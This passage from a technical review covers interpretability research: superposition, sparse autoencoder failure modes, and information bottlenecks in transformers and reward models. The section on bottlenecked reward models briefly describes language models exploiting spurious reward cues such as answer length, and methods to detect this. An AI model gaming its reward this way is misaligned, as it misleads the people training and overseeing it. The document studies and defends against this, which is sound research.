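Natural data may have true factors, the separate causes that produced them, even if researchers have not identified them all. This is plausible for a robot in a box, where each motor can move on its own, but harder to defend for a paragraph of text. The paragraph's causes include the writer's knowledge, mood and intended reader, and nobody can set these one at a time and generate the paragraph again. If there is no single correct list of factors, alignment is defined only relative to a chosen description, and a low score may reflect a poor description as easily as a poor code.

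## Sparse codes for language models

Nobody can list the factors behind a paragraph of text, but a language model must represent something about the paragraph to predict what comes next. Researchers can therefore look for concepts in the model's activations instead of in the data. A model with fewer dimensions than concepts has to mix the concepts together. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to separate them, but the SAE's capacity is also limited, so it can mix them again.

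### More concepts than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a small network to squeeze five artificial concepts into two numbers and then rebuild them. Some concepts counted for more than others in the loss, and the decoder ended with a ReLU, which replaces negative outputs with zero. The result depended on how often the concepts were absent:

- When the concepts were always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three, much as reverse water-filling would.
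- When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored the four most important ones as two pairs of opposite directions.
- At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

The last two cases are examples of superposition, which causes interference between concepts. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a concept with strength 1 gives each neighbour a false reading of cos 72°, or 0.31. It gives the other two a reading of −0.81, which the ReLU removes. The decoder can subtract a small false reading, but these readings add up when several concepts are present at once. This happens less often when concepts are rarer.

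Limited capacity can thus make neurons polysemantic. Large models have room for far more features than this one, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved how much a similar network can reduce its loss with and without superposition. Their network has d dimensions, each input is non-zero with probability p, and the decoder raises its output to an odd power m. Without superposition, or with a linear decoder, the loss falls by at most order pd. With superposition and very sparse inputs, it falls by order pdᵐ. For ten dimensions and a cubic decoder, that is about 100 times as much, ignoring constants. The proof assumes that all inputs are equally important. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025)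 reports that when frequencies differ, the network tends to keep the more frequent concepts. Most concepts in its toy model had a direction of length close to 1, meaning the network kept them, or close to 0, meaning it dropped them.

A shortage of dimensions is not enough to produce superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) compressed transformers that reversed or sorted short sequences. The reversal model started with 45 dimensions but needed only about 12. When the researchers compressed it further, it lost features and eventually failed at the task, instead of storing more features than it had dimensions. They suggest that such tasks use the same features on most inputs, so interference between features would do too much damage.

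### A second code with its own limit

An SAE takes a vector of activations x from a trained model and computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The function σ sets most entries to zero. A TopK SAE keeps only the K largest entries, while other SAEs penalise large entries or learn a threshold. L0 is the average number of active features.

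An SAE is therefore another code with a rate and a distortion, but both differ from those of a β-VAE:

| | β-VAE | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| What it encodes | Images | Activations of a trained model |
| Rate | KL term, in nats | Number of active features |
| Width of the code | Usually about ten latents | Often tens of thousands of features, more than the activations have dimensions |
| Distortion | Error in pixels | Error in activations |
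| Noise in the code | Yes | No |

Limiting the number of active features doesn't limit how much information each one carries, since without noise a single active feature could in principle carry an unlimited amount. The limit also doesn't account for the bits needed to specify which features are active, although picking one feature from a million takes twice as many bits as picking one from a thousand.

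Counting active features has one advantage over counting nats, because rotating the code changes the count. Suppose exactly one of two features is active at a time. A 45° rotation makes both entries non-zero, which doubles the count. An SAE's objective therefore favours particular directions without needing independent noise. These directions describe the activations with the fewest active features, but they need not each stand for one concept.

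### The price of one concept per feature

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, add a third quantity to rate and distortion. They assume that each activation vector is a sum of known directions v_ℓ, one for each concept present. For an SAE whose m features have directions d_i, they define polysemanticity as

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(1 - \max_{\ell}\,\cos^2(d_i, v_\ell)\right)$$

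A feature that points along one concept adds 0 to the sum. An equal mix of two perpendicular concepts adds ½, and an equal mix of three adds ⅔.

They then ask for the lowest rate that keeps both distortion and polysemanticity within given limits:

$$R^*(D_0, P_0) = \min\,\{R : D \le D_0,\; P \le P_0\}$$

Their first theorem is that tightening the limit on polysemanticity never lowers this rate. This follows from the definition, because a tighter limit rules out some SAEs and adds none. The same would be true of any number assigned to an SAE, even an irrelevant one. The theorem also allows the rate to stay the same, and the substantive claim is that it can increase.

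To show this, Mencattini and colleagues simplify the problem. Concepts are either present or absent, their directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the SAE has no bias terms, and each feature writes whole concepts. A monosemantic SAE that writes only concepts that are present, and each of them once, then obeys a simple law. If it writes a concept, the rate goes up by 1. If it misses the concept, the squared error goes up by 1. On average,

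$$D + R = \mathbb{E}\,\|c\|_0$$

where ‖c‖₀ is the number of concepts present. A feature that writes two concepts at once can beat this total, because it removes two units of error for one unit of rate.

Suppose there are three concepts, i, j and k, but the SAE has only two features, both of which may be active at once. Concept i is the least common, so the best monosemantic SAE represents j and k. The alternative merges i and j into one feature, which is active only when both are present, and keeps k separate.

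| Concepts present | Probability | Error with j and k separate | Error with i and j merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| i and j | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| i, j and k | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| j only | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| j and k | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| k only | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Merging lowers the loss by 0.20. In general, Mencattini and colleagues show that this merge beats the monosemantic code for j and k when

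$$P(i,j\text{ only}) + P(\text{all three}) > P(j\text{ only}) + P(j,k\text{ only})$$

which here means 0.35 > 0.15. Adding a third feature does not remove the advantage of mixing:

| Features | Rate | Distortion | Sum | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| j, k | 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.25 | 0 |
| i + j, k | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| i, j, k | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| i + j, j, k | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.17 |

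In the last row, the feature for j is active only when i is absent. This SAE rebuilds every input perfectly, like the monosemantic SAE above it, but at a lower rate. The general theorem on the strict gap concerns cases like this. If no monosemantic SAE within the rate budget reaches the lowest error possible at that budget, the theorem gives a lower bound on the extra rate a monosemantic SAE would need to reach that error.

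Mencattini and colleagues argue that merging depends on how often concepts occur together, not on whether they are correlated. Their condition for merging concepts i and j amounts to i being present in more than half of the inputs that contain j. Three independent concepts that are each present 60% of the time satisfy it, and merging two of them lowers the loss by 0.12. But SAEs are built for concepts that are usually absent. If i is present in fewer than half of all inputs, it can meet the condition only if it is positively correlated with j.

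### Hedging and absorption

The merged code with two features is an example of feature hedging, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, describe as a fault of SAEs with too few features. Their simplest test used two concepts and an SAE with one feature. Suppose that the feature is active exactly when concept 1 is present. To minimise the squared error, the bias should equal the average input without concept 1, and the feature should add the difference between the averages with and without it:

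$$d = v_1 + \left[P(2\,|\,1) - P(2\,|\,\text{not }1)\right]v_2$$

For the probabilities in their experiments, this gives:

| Relation between the concepts | P(2 given 1) | P(2 without 1) | Share of concept 2 in the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Concept 2 occurs only with concept 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

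The trained SAEs followed this pattern. With independent concepts, the feature was pure, and the bias contained concept 2 with a weight of 0.2. With negative correlation, the feature contained concept 2 with a negative weight. A strong sparsity penalty prevented mixing when the correlation was positive, but not in the second or fourth case.

The formula also suggests why the two papers disagree about correlation. Mencattini and colleagues assume there is no bias term. Without one, the feature would have to write the whole average, v₁ + P(2 | 1)v₂, so it would mix even independent concepts.

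To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old features moved along the new directions. They subtracted the movement expected along random directions. In one case, a new feature responded to style sheet links in web pages, and the old feature that lost most of this direction responded to the "rel" attribute, which such links use. Hedging fell sharply as the SAEs became wider, but persisted even with 65,536 features.

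Wider SAEs are more prone to feature absorption, the fault in the last row of the three-concept table. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues reproduced it in *A is for Absorption* (2024) with one concept present 25% of the time and another present 5% of the time, always together with the first. A monosemantic SAE would have 0.30 active features on average. The trained SAE averaged only 0.25, because when both concepts were present it activated only the second feature, which represented them both.

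A clearer example comes from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, in which one feature seemed to represent "starts with S" but did not activate on the word "short". Instead, a feature for "short" activated, and its direction included part of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed that part, switching off the "short" feature no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. An SAE feature used to detect deception could therefore miss particular kinds of deception without warning.

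Choosing a middle width trades absorption against hedging. Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of features, each of which must reconstruct the activations on its own. This reduces absorption because a general feature in a small group can't leave gaps for specific features outside the group to fill. But each small group is a narrow SAE, so hedging gets worse. Chanin and colleagues improved several scores by giving the smaller groups less weight in the loss, but neither fault disappeared.

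### Too few active features

Even an SAE with enough features can mix concepts if too few features can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated data from 50 correlated concepts, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 5, every feature was a mixture, but with an L0 of 18, many were still correct.

They also built an SAE with the true directions and limited it to 5 active features. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE. Ranking SAEs by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, as is common, would therefore place the wrong one first. They proved that when L0 is too low, the correct directions are not even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from them.

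An SAE that started with a tight limit, with L0 raised from 2 to 11, still had many mixed features, while one with L0 lowered from 20 to 11 recovered the concepts. This result is the opposite of the advice for β-VAEs, where Burgess and colleagues start with a small capacity and raise it. That schedule works less well for SAEs because their early features already contain parts of the missing concepts.

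Nobody knows the right L0 for an SAE trained on a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring how similar the features' directions are, because mixing features makes their directions share components. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Performance on sparse probing, which tests how well a few features can identify known concepts, also peaked near that value. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. The similarity measure is better at ruling out very low L0 values than at finding the best one, because similarity sometimes stays almost flat over a wide range.

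There may not be a single best L0. In the absorption study, features for first letters in Gemma 2 2B were cleanest at an L0 of roughly 25 to 100, depending on the layer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found signs that the same L0 can be too low for some features and too high for others.

### Counting bits instead of features

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) replace L0 with the number of bits needed to send the code. If each active value takes B bits and there are D features to choose from, the description length is at most about

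$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

The paper applies this to an SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on average. At 7 bits per value, the SAE needs about 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending all 768 activations directly. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. The formula gives about 2,006 bits for this case, although the paper reports 13,993. The comparison favours the SAE somewhat, because its code loses 7% of the variance and the other two lose none.

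Very sparse and very dense codes both have long descriptions, so a description-length criterion favours intermediate sparsity. On MNIST digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with the same reconstruction error. The shortest descriptions came from SAEs whose features looked like pen strokes. Sparser SAEs learned near-complete digits, and denser ones learned small spots.

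Minimising description length can also discourage features that stand for combinations of concepts. Suppose that A and B are each present 10% of the time. Adding a separate feature for "A and B" always lowers L0, but if the concepts are independent, it raises the description length from 0.94 to 0.95 bits. If they occur together 8% of the time, the extra feature lowers the description length to 0.69 bits.

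The criterion matters even more when one concept implies another, as "bird" implies "animal". Ayonrinde and colleagues propose sending the general concept first, and the specific one only if the general one is present. For the two concepts in the absorption experiment, the costs are:

| Code | Active features | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Each concept sent separately | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| General feature off when the specific one is on | 0.25 | 1.01 |
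| General concept first, specific one only if needed | 0.30 | 0.99 |

Absorption gives a lower L0, but the conditional code needs slightly fewer bits and keeps the concepts separate. This weakens a conclusion Mencattini and colleagues draw from their theorem, that lowering polysemanticity without a penalty requires "changing the training distribution, not the architecture or the optimizer". Their conclusion applies when the rate is a count of active features. Under a different measure of rate, a monosemantic code can have the lowest rate for the same data.

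A compressed code can still be unreadable, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that a person be able to understand each feature without knowing which others are active. They train many SAEs and compare those with equal error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that this comparison cannot be used to choose L0 for an SAE of a given width, because changing L0 changes the error.

### Measuring superposition with an SAE

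Bereska and colleagues also use information theory, but to measure superposition in the original network. They calculate each SAE feature's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs, and then

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

where H is the entropy in nats and N is the number of neurons. If the SAE uses 1,000 features equally, F is 1,000, but it is much smaller if a few features dominate. A ψ above 1 means that the network has more effective features than neurons, which the researchers describe as lossy compression.

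In tests on 100 toy networks that each represented 20 features with 5 neurons, the measure's estimates from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated from the networks' own weights. For one early layer of Pythia-70M, the paper gives 5,600 effective features in its text and 10,000 in a figure. Both are far more than the layer's roughly 500 neurons.

Absolute counts depend on the SAE. With a weak sparsity penalty, F kept growing as the researchers added features to the SAE, because it split existing features into finer ones. They recommend comparing networks only under identical settings. Even then, feature hedging or absorption could affect one network's count more than another's.

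### What the toy models leave out

Most of this theory assumes that concept directions are perpendicular. This requires at least as many dimensions as concepts, so the SAE has no superposition to undo. Mencattini and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulation with 20 concepts in 6 dimensions, but their exact law and the three-concept results do not cover that case.

Real concepts also vary in strength, and the hedging experiments show that a feature can mix in a small amount of another concept. Mencattini and colleagues allow only whole concepts, so their inequality compares only merging concepts with keeping them separate. An SAE can therefore be slightly polysemantic in practice even when the inequality favours separate features.

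Their measure depends only on a feature's direction, not on when the feature is active. In the three-concept example, i never occurs without j, so the merged feature is active exactly when i is present. A person could reasonably label it "i", but it counts as half mixed under the measure. The "starts with S" feature could also point in exactly the right direction and still miss the word "short". Their proofs allow a second score for the directions the encoder responds to, but this also requires a list of the true concepts.

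### An audit of interpretability metrics

Without such a list, researchers rely on indirect measures. Mencattini and colleagues audited nine of them from SAEBench, a public benchmark, using published SAEs for Gemma. They looked for pairs in which one SAE was at least as good as the other on both rate and distortion, and better on at least one. They reasoned that the better SAE should be at least as polysemantic as the other, since it meets a tighter budget. A metric's violation rate is the share of pairs in which the better SAE scores as less polysemantic. They also calculated a rank correlation, which is close to +1 if measured polysemanticity falls steadily as the budgets loosen.

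| Metric | Violation rate, TopK | Rank correlation, TopK | Violation rate, ReLU | Rank correlation, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInterp | 0.89 | −0.68 | 0.99 | −0.63 |
| Absorption | 0.48 | +0.18 | 0.77 | −0.23 |
| Splitting | 0.44 | +0.21 | 0.41 | −0.11 |
| Sparse probing | 0.35 | +0.19 | 0.71 | −0.30 |

A random metric would have a violation rate of about 0.5. AutoInterp, which uses a language model to judge how interpretable the features are, did worst on both types of SAE. Sparse probing did best on TopK SAEs, but not on ReLU SAEs.

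These results are weaker evidence against the metrics than they seem. The theorem compares the best possible SAEs under different budgets, but the audit compares individual trained SAEs. In every audited pair, the worse SAE is by definition not optimal for rate and distortion. It may have given up some performance for purer features, as the audit assumes, or it may just be worse overall.

The three-concept example shows that the true polysemanticity measure can fail the same test. Suppose an SAE has one feature for j and another that responds to k but writes both i and k. Its rate is 0.90 and its distortion is 0.65. The monosemantic SAE for j and k has the same rate but a distortion of 0.35, so the audit requires it to be at least as polysemantic as the first SAE. But its polysemanticity is 0, and the first SAE's is 0.25.

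Hedging could produce such pairs. At the same L0, a narrow SAE will usually have a larger error than a wide one and tends to mix more concepts. A metric that correctly scored the narrow SAE lower for this mixing would violate the audit's rule. AutoInterp's violation rate of 0.89 means that in most pairs, the SAE with the better rate and distortion also had features that the language model rated as more interpretable. The metric could be faulty, but the SAEs could also differ in quality.

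Mencattini and colleagues describe their criterion as necessary but not sufficient, and present the audit as evidence of misalignment rather than a definitive measurement. For pairs of trained SAEs, even calling the criterion necessary requires assuming that each SAE is close to the best possible for its polysemanticity. A fairer test would use synthetic activations with known concepts, so that researchers could compare each metric with the true value.

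## Capacity limits trained into transformers

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a capacity limit built into training constrains the model itself. But the exact bottleneck objective does not favour one arrangement of the code over another. Researchers can address this by using many small bottlenecks, each on a channel whose role in the computation they already know.

### One bottleneck for each input

Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information*, tried this on tables of data. Their method, the distributed information bottleneck, gives each input feature xᵢ its own encoder and its own noisy code uᵢ. A network then combines the codes to predict the target y in any way it likes. The loss is the usual variational bound with a separate KL term for each feature:

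$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(y\,|\,u_1,\dots,u_n)\right] + \beta\sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(u_i\,|\,x_i)\,\|\,r(u_i)\big)\right]$$

Relabelling is still possible, but only within one feature's code. Information about the time of day can't mix with information about the temperature until both have passed through their bottlenecks.

In one test, the model used 12 descriptors of the date, time and weather to predict how many bikes people would rent. Murphy and Bassett raised β gradually during a single training run, producing a series of models. To read a code, they measured how much the noisy codes for each pair of values overlapped. If two codes overlap completely, the network cannot tell those values apart.

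| Total information | Distinctions the codes preserved |
|---|---|
| 2 bits | Commuting times, the middle of the night and all other hours; to some extent, hot and cold |
| 4 bits | Also working days and other days, and the morning and evening commutes |
| 8 to 16 bits | Nearly everything about the hour, finer steps in temperature, and winter and the warmer seasons |

With 4 bits, the model did about as well as models that add up a separate effect for each feature, which had a typical error of about 100 rentals. With the bottlenecks almost fully open, its error fell to 38.0, close to the 36.2 of the best unrestricted model in the comparison. Results on some other datasets were middling.

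The overlaps show which distinctions reach the network, but not what the network does with them. Murphy and Bassett acknowledge this and warn that the codes are easy to over-interpret. For example, one bit need not be the answer to a yes/no question, because it can consist of partial distinctions among many values. A feature with no bits may still be relevant. The loss penalizes the information from each feature separately, so if two features are nearly identical, encoding both increases the penalty but adds little new information.

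In *Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning*, Murphy and Bassett (2024) applied the method to simulated glass under strain. The model used 100 density measurements to predict whether the particles in a small region were about to rearrange. With one bit of information from these measurements, it was right 71.8% of the time. Most of that bit came from two measurements. For each, the code recorded roughly whether the density was above or below a cutoff. With 20 bits, accuracy rose to 91.3%, but the information came from many more measurements, which makes the model harder to summarise.

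### A bottleneck on every attention head

In *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, Kieran Murphy later moved the bottlenecks inside a transformer. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a separate residual stream for each. In every block, attention heads first pass information between patches, and a small network then processes each patch on its own. Information can therefore move between patches only through attention.

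Murphy used ViT-Tiny, a small model with 12 blocks of three heads each, and trained it on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. For each patch, a head computes an update Δ from the patches it attends to. An ordinary transformer projects this update and adds it to the patch's residual stream. Murphy's version first encodes Δ as a set of noisy latents z, then decodes z into an approximation of Δ and adds that instead. The head can look wherever it likes, but it has to pay for what it writes. Each of the 36 heads has its own encoder and decoder, and the loss is

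$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} + \beta\sum_{\text{heads}}\;\sum_{\text{patches}} \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\,|\,\Delta)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\right]$$

The penalty is zero for an update that is the same for every patch in every image. At a penalty of one nat per patch, the updates from all 36 heads together carry at most about 1.44 bits to an average patch, less than is needed to distinguish three equally likely messages. With 196 patches per image, the limit is about 280 bits per image. The penalty applies to all variation in the updates, including information that the receiving patch already had.

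Without attention, the model classified 69.2% of validation images correctly, compared with 78.2% for an unmodified ViT-Tiny. Using about one nat of information for every ten patches raised accuracy by one or two percentage points, and using about one nat per patch added roughly two more. Over much of the range, each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the information by the same factor. With β = 0, accuracy was still up to a percentage point below the unmodified model's, so the bottlenecks themselves may slightly reduce accuracy.

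Murphy counted a head as active if it used more than 0.01 nats on at least one patch in the validation set. One head was active at β = 10, four at β = 4, fourteen at β = 1 and all 36 at β = 0.01.

Heads could stay active at β = 10, even though an ideal bottleneck is empty once β reaches 1, because a short message can reduce the loss by more than its own information content. The classifier averages over all the patches, so information from every patch reaches the output even without attention, but simple averaging combines their evidence crudely. Without attention, the patches disagree widely, and their top choices often include more than 50 different classes for a single image. A short message can correct such predictions, much as one nat about the blob's position improves the prediction of hundreds of pixels.

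### Reading the single head

At β = 10, the only active head was in the last block. It used a single latent, so each message was one positive or negative number. This also avoids the problem of rotated axes, because there is no other latent to mix with. Most patches received almost the same message, and for 99% of patches the message used less than 0.5 nats.

To find out what the number meant, Murphy looked at the 0.1% of patches whose messages carried the most information. Those with strongly negative messages often belonged to a repeated pattern, which suggested that the head was marking patches that resemble others in the same image.

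He tested this by picking a random patch in each of 1,024 images and pasting copies of it elsewhere in the image. The message became more negative as the number of copies rose from 4 to 16 to 64, and the head attended to the copies. One head in the β = 4 model responded the same way, but another showed no systematic effect, which makes it less likely that pasting patches disturbs every head in this way.

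Murphy also trained three models at β = 10 from different random starts. Each had an active head that seemed to respond to repetition. To compare these heads, he estimated how much information their messages shared about the patches, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found high agreement. This measure doesn't depend on how each head encodes the information, so it would still detect a match if one head used positive numbers where another used negative ones.

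This is unusually good evidence for what a learned feature means, because Murphy changed the supposed cause and the message changed as predicted. But the test shows only what drives the message, and inspecting a feature also requires knowing how changing the message would alter the classification. The mark may let the model adjust for large areas of grass or brick, which would otherwise contribute the same evidence to the average many times. If so, the head's role depends on the averaging step, and a transformer that combines its patches differently might learn something else first. Murphy lists this step among the design choices that could affect his results.

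The models that were easier to interpret were also less accurate. Accuracy approached that of the unmodified model only when many heads were sending messages, and individual heads became harder to interpret as their functions diversified. The simpler models were of limited help in interpreting the more accurate ones. Traces of the repetition signal appeared in one head of the β = 4 model and one head of the β = 1 model, but Murphy found few other strong matches between the four active heads of the first and the fourteen of the second. Each value of β also required a separate training run of 1,000 passes through the data.

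A version of this model with no attention reaches 69.2% accuracy, so most of the accuracy comes from the processing within each patch. The bottlenecks do not restrict that processing, so even a full account of the messages would leave most of the model unexplained.

### Bottlenecks added after training

Researchers can also put a bottleneck into a finished network to find out which parts of an input matter. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, did this with two trained image classifiers, keeping the classifiers' own weights fixed. At a chosen layer, they replaced the activations R with a mixture of signal and noise:

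$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon$$

The noise ε has the same mean and variance as the layer's usual activations. At λ = 1 the signal passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise remains. For each image, the researchers searched for the values of λ that let through as little information as possible while preserving the correct classification, which produced a heatmap in bits per pixel. In one example, monkeys' faces received up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree received almost none.

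The method did better than ten alternatives in five of six settings. Its estimate can only overstate the information, so a region that scores zero is guaranteed to be unnecessary for the classification. However, Schulz and colleagues note that information from such a region "might still be used when no noise is added", which is how the network normally runs. If a photograph shows two equally good clues, the search can block one and keep the other, even though the original network used both.

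A second concern is that the network never encountered these mixtures of signal and noise during training, so its response to them may reveal little about its usual behaviour. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied this problem using networks whose weights they set by hand, so they knew exactly which pixels mattered. To imitate a trained network facing unfamiliar data, they took a network that counted pixels of certain colours and added channels that responded unpredictably to any unfamiliar colour. They concluded that the common practice of checking explanations by altering parts of the input and watching the output is unreliable. Some of the tests in which Schulz and colleagues' method did well were of this kind.

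The choice of layer is also a compromise. According to *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), the method's approximation of the activations is most accurate in the deepest hidden layer. But deep layers have a coarser grid than the image, so researchers must stretch the result to fit, which makes the heatmap less exact. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) extended the approach to pretrained language models, where it outperformed two widely used attribution methods on four datasets.

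A bottleneck present throughout training avoids both problems with faithfulness. The model has adapted to the noise, and a message that the bottleneck blocks cannot influence the output. However, researchers are then studying a different model, usually a less capable one. Someone who needs to explain a model already in use is limited to a bottleneck added after training.

### Bottlenecked reward models

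Researchers have trained language models with an information bottleneck for use as reward models. A reward model learns from human preferences to score a language model's answers, and developers then train the language model to earn high scores. If the reward model relies on a spurious cue, such as the length of an answer, the language model can exploit it. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to filter out such cues with a bottleneck that keeps only what helps predict the preference. A follow-up paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), also used the bottleneck's compressed code to detect when a language model was exploiting its reward.

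In *Compression at a Cost* (2026), Liu and Shukla examined what such a bottleneck removes. They trained reward models on safety preferences at several values of β, then fitted sparse autoencoders to the representations just before and just after the bottleneck. The features they classed as spurious disappeared completely, while features related to safety remained but became weaker. On RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, the standard models had a higher average score than the best bottlenecked one. Liu and Shukla describe the bottlenecked models as specialised safety auditors that are worse at judging preferences in general.

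This fits the Gaussian theory, in which a compression penalty strong enough to eliminate spurious features also blurs useful ones. The loss of general ability is also unsurprising, because fitting a code to safety preferences does not reward keeping the information that matters for other judgements.

The 100% figure warrants more caution. A feature can vanish from a sparse autoencoder because the information is gone, or because the autoencoder has merged the feature with another one. A probe trained to detect the spurious cue after the bottleneck would test more directly whether the information is gone.

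### Limits inside language models

A reward model's bottleneck compresses a representation near the output, so it does not make the earlier layers easier to read. *Learning to Abstract with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* (Behjati, Fehr and Henderson, 2023) placed bottlenecks within the layers of a small text transformer. The transformer's six-layer encoder took individual characters as input, and its two-layer decoder was trained to reconstruct the original text after some characters had been deleted. The last three encoder layers could drop vectors altogether. Training also penalized the information in each vector in these layers, and the penalty increased from layer to layer.

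The lower bottlenecked layers kept about 99% of their vectors, and the last kept about 35%. In that layer, attention grouped the characters into segments that often matched words, although the model was trained without word-boundary labels. The segments scored 78.9 out of 100 for agreement with the real words, compared with 64.5 for an ordinary transformer. Behjati and colleagues explain that characters within a word are the most strongly correlated, so grouping them removes the most redundancy.

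The experiment does not show how much the capacity limit reduces accuracy, because the researchers trained the ordinary transformer to reach the same validation loss. A person can also read only how the model divides up the text, such as which vector stands for a particular word, and not what the vector records about that word. In *Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck*, Fehr (2025) later applied the method to pretrained transformers and reported better performance on unfamiliar kinds of data.

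Other researchers have simplified larger language models by restricting their connections instead of pricing information. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, trained models in which attention and the feed-forward networks write to separate streams, and limited how far the attention heads could mix their outputs. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, started from pretrained models and gave every attention edge, the link from one token to another within a head, a gate that is either open or closed. They then continued training to minimise the number of open gates while holding the prediction loss near a target:

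$$\min\;\sum_{\text{layers}}\mathbb{E}\left[\text{open edges}\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{prediction loss} \le \tau$$

AnnealedVAE fixes the capacity and minimises the error, whereas this method fixes the error and minimises the capacity.

| Model | Size | What the researchers limited | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerce and Fox | 29 million parameters | Mixing between heads | Validation loss 8% higher with fully independent heads |
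| Draye and colleagues, GPT-2 | 124 million | Open attention edges, down to 0.22% | Loss from 3.48 to 3.50 |
| Draye and colleagues, OLMo | 7 billion | Open attention edges, down to 0.44% | Loss from 2.25 to 2.29 |

With their higher loss, the last two models assign the correct next token about 2% and 4% less probability on average. In return, an average head in GPT-2 uses fewer than ten edges in a sequence of 64 tokens. To account for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer on simple tasks, Draye and colleagues needed up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer edges than in the original models.

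These drops in performance are much smaller than the nine points of accuracy between the two ends of Murphy's range, but the limits are not equivalent. An open edge can carry a vector of any complexity, just as an active feature in a sparse autoencoder can carry any amount of information. Limiting the number of edges therefore makes it easier to see where information travels, but does not make the information simpler. The closest counterpart to Murphy's experiment would be a language model with billions of parameters and a penalty on every bit that attention writes, but none of these models has both. Draye and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, which are sparse codes fitted to a model after training, to interpret what passes along the remaining edges.

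## From separate features to features a person can read

A capacity limit makes a network's messages shorter, but a shorter message is not always easier to read. File compression is the extreme case. If a program compresses a book as far as possible without losing a word, each bit in the compressed file is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and knowing some of the bits does not help to predict the others. If any pattern remained, a better program could use it to shorten the file further. The file therefore looks random, although anyone with the right program can recover the whole book from it.

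### What a short code leaves out

A smaller example shows how compression destroys readability. Suppose that objects come in five shapes and five colours, each numbered 0 to 4, and that all 25 combinations are equally common. Recording the two properties separately takes three bits each, or six in total. A program can save one bit by giving each combination the number 5 × shape + colour and writing that number in binary:

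| Object | Number | Code | Second bit flipped | New object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 0, colour 0 | 0 | 00000 | 01000 | Shape 1, colour 3 |
| Shape 0, colour 4 | 4 | 00100 | 01100 | Shape 2, colour 2 |
| Shape 2, colour 3 | 13 | 01101 | 00101 | Shape 1, colour 0 |

The second bit affects both properties, and its effect depends on the other bits. A person could still look up 25 combinations in a table. With ten such properties, the joint code saves 6 bits out of 30, but the table has almost ten million rows.

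Similarly, if a VAE's codes match the prior exactly, they have the same distribution as random noise, so no one can tell what they mean from their statistics.

To read a code, a person needs each part to have the same meaning whatever values the other parts take. Neighbouring values should stand for similar things, so that the person can predict the effect of a small change. The person also has to know the meaning or be able to learn it, and only a few parts should matter at a time, because nobody can keep track of hundreds. Alignment with the factors gives each latent a constant meaning, and noise encourages neighbouring values to stand for similar images. Neither ensures that people have a word for the factor or can follow all the latents at once.

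### Rebuilding pictures by hand

Ross and colleagues test how well people can use a code in practice by having them adjust one control per latent until a picture matches a target. On rendered data, the two pictures had to agree by 90%, and participants could skip a question after 30 seconds. For handwritten digits, the thresholds were 75% and 45 seconds.

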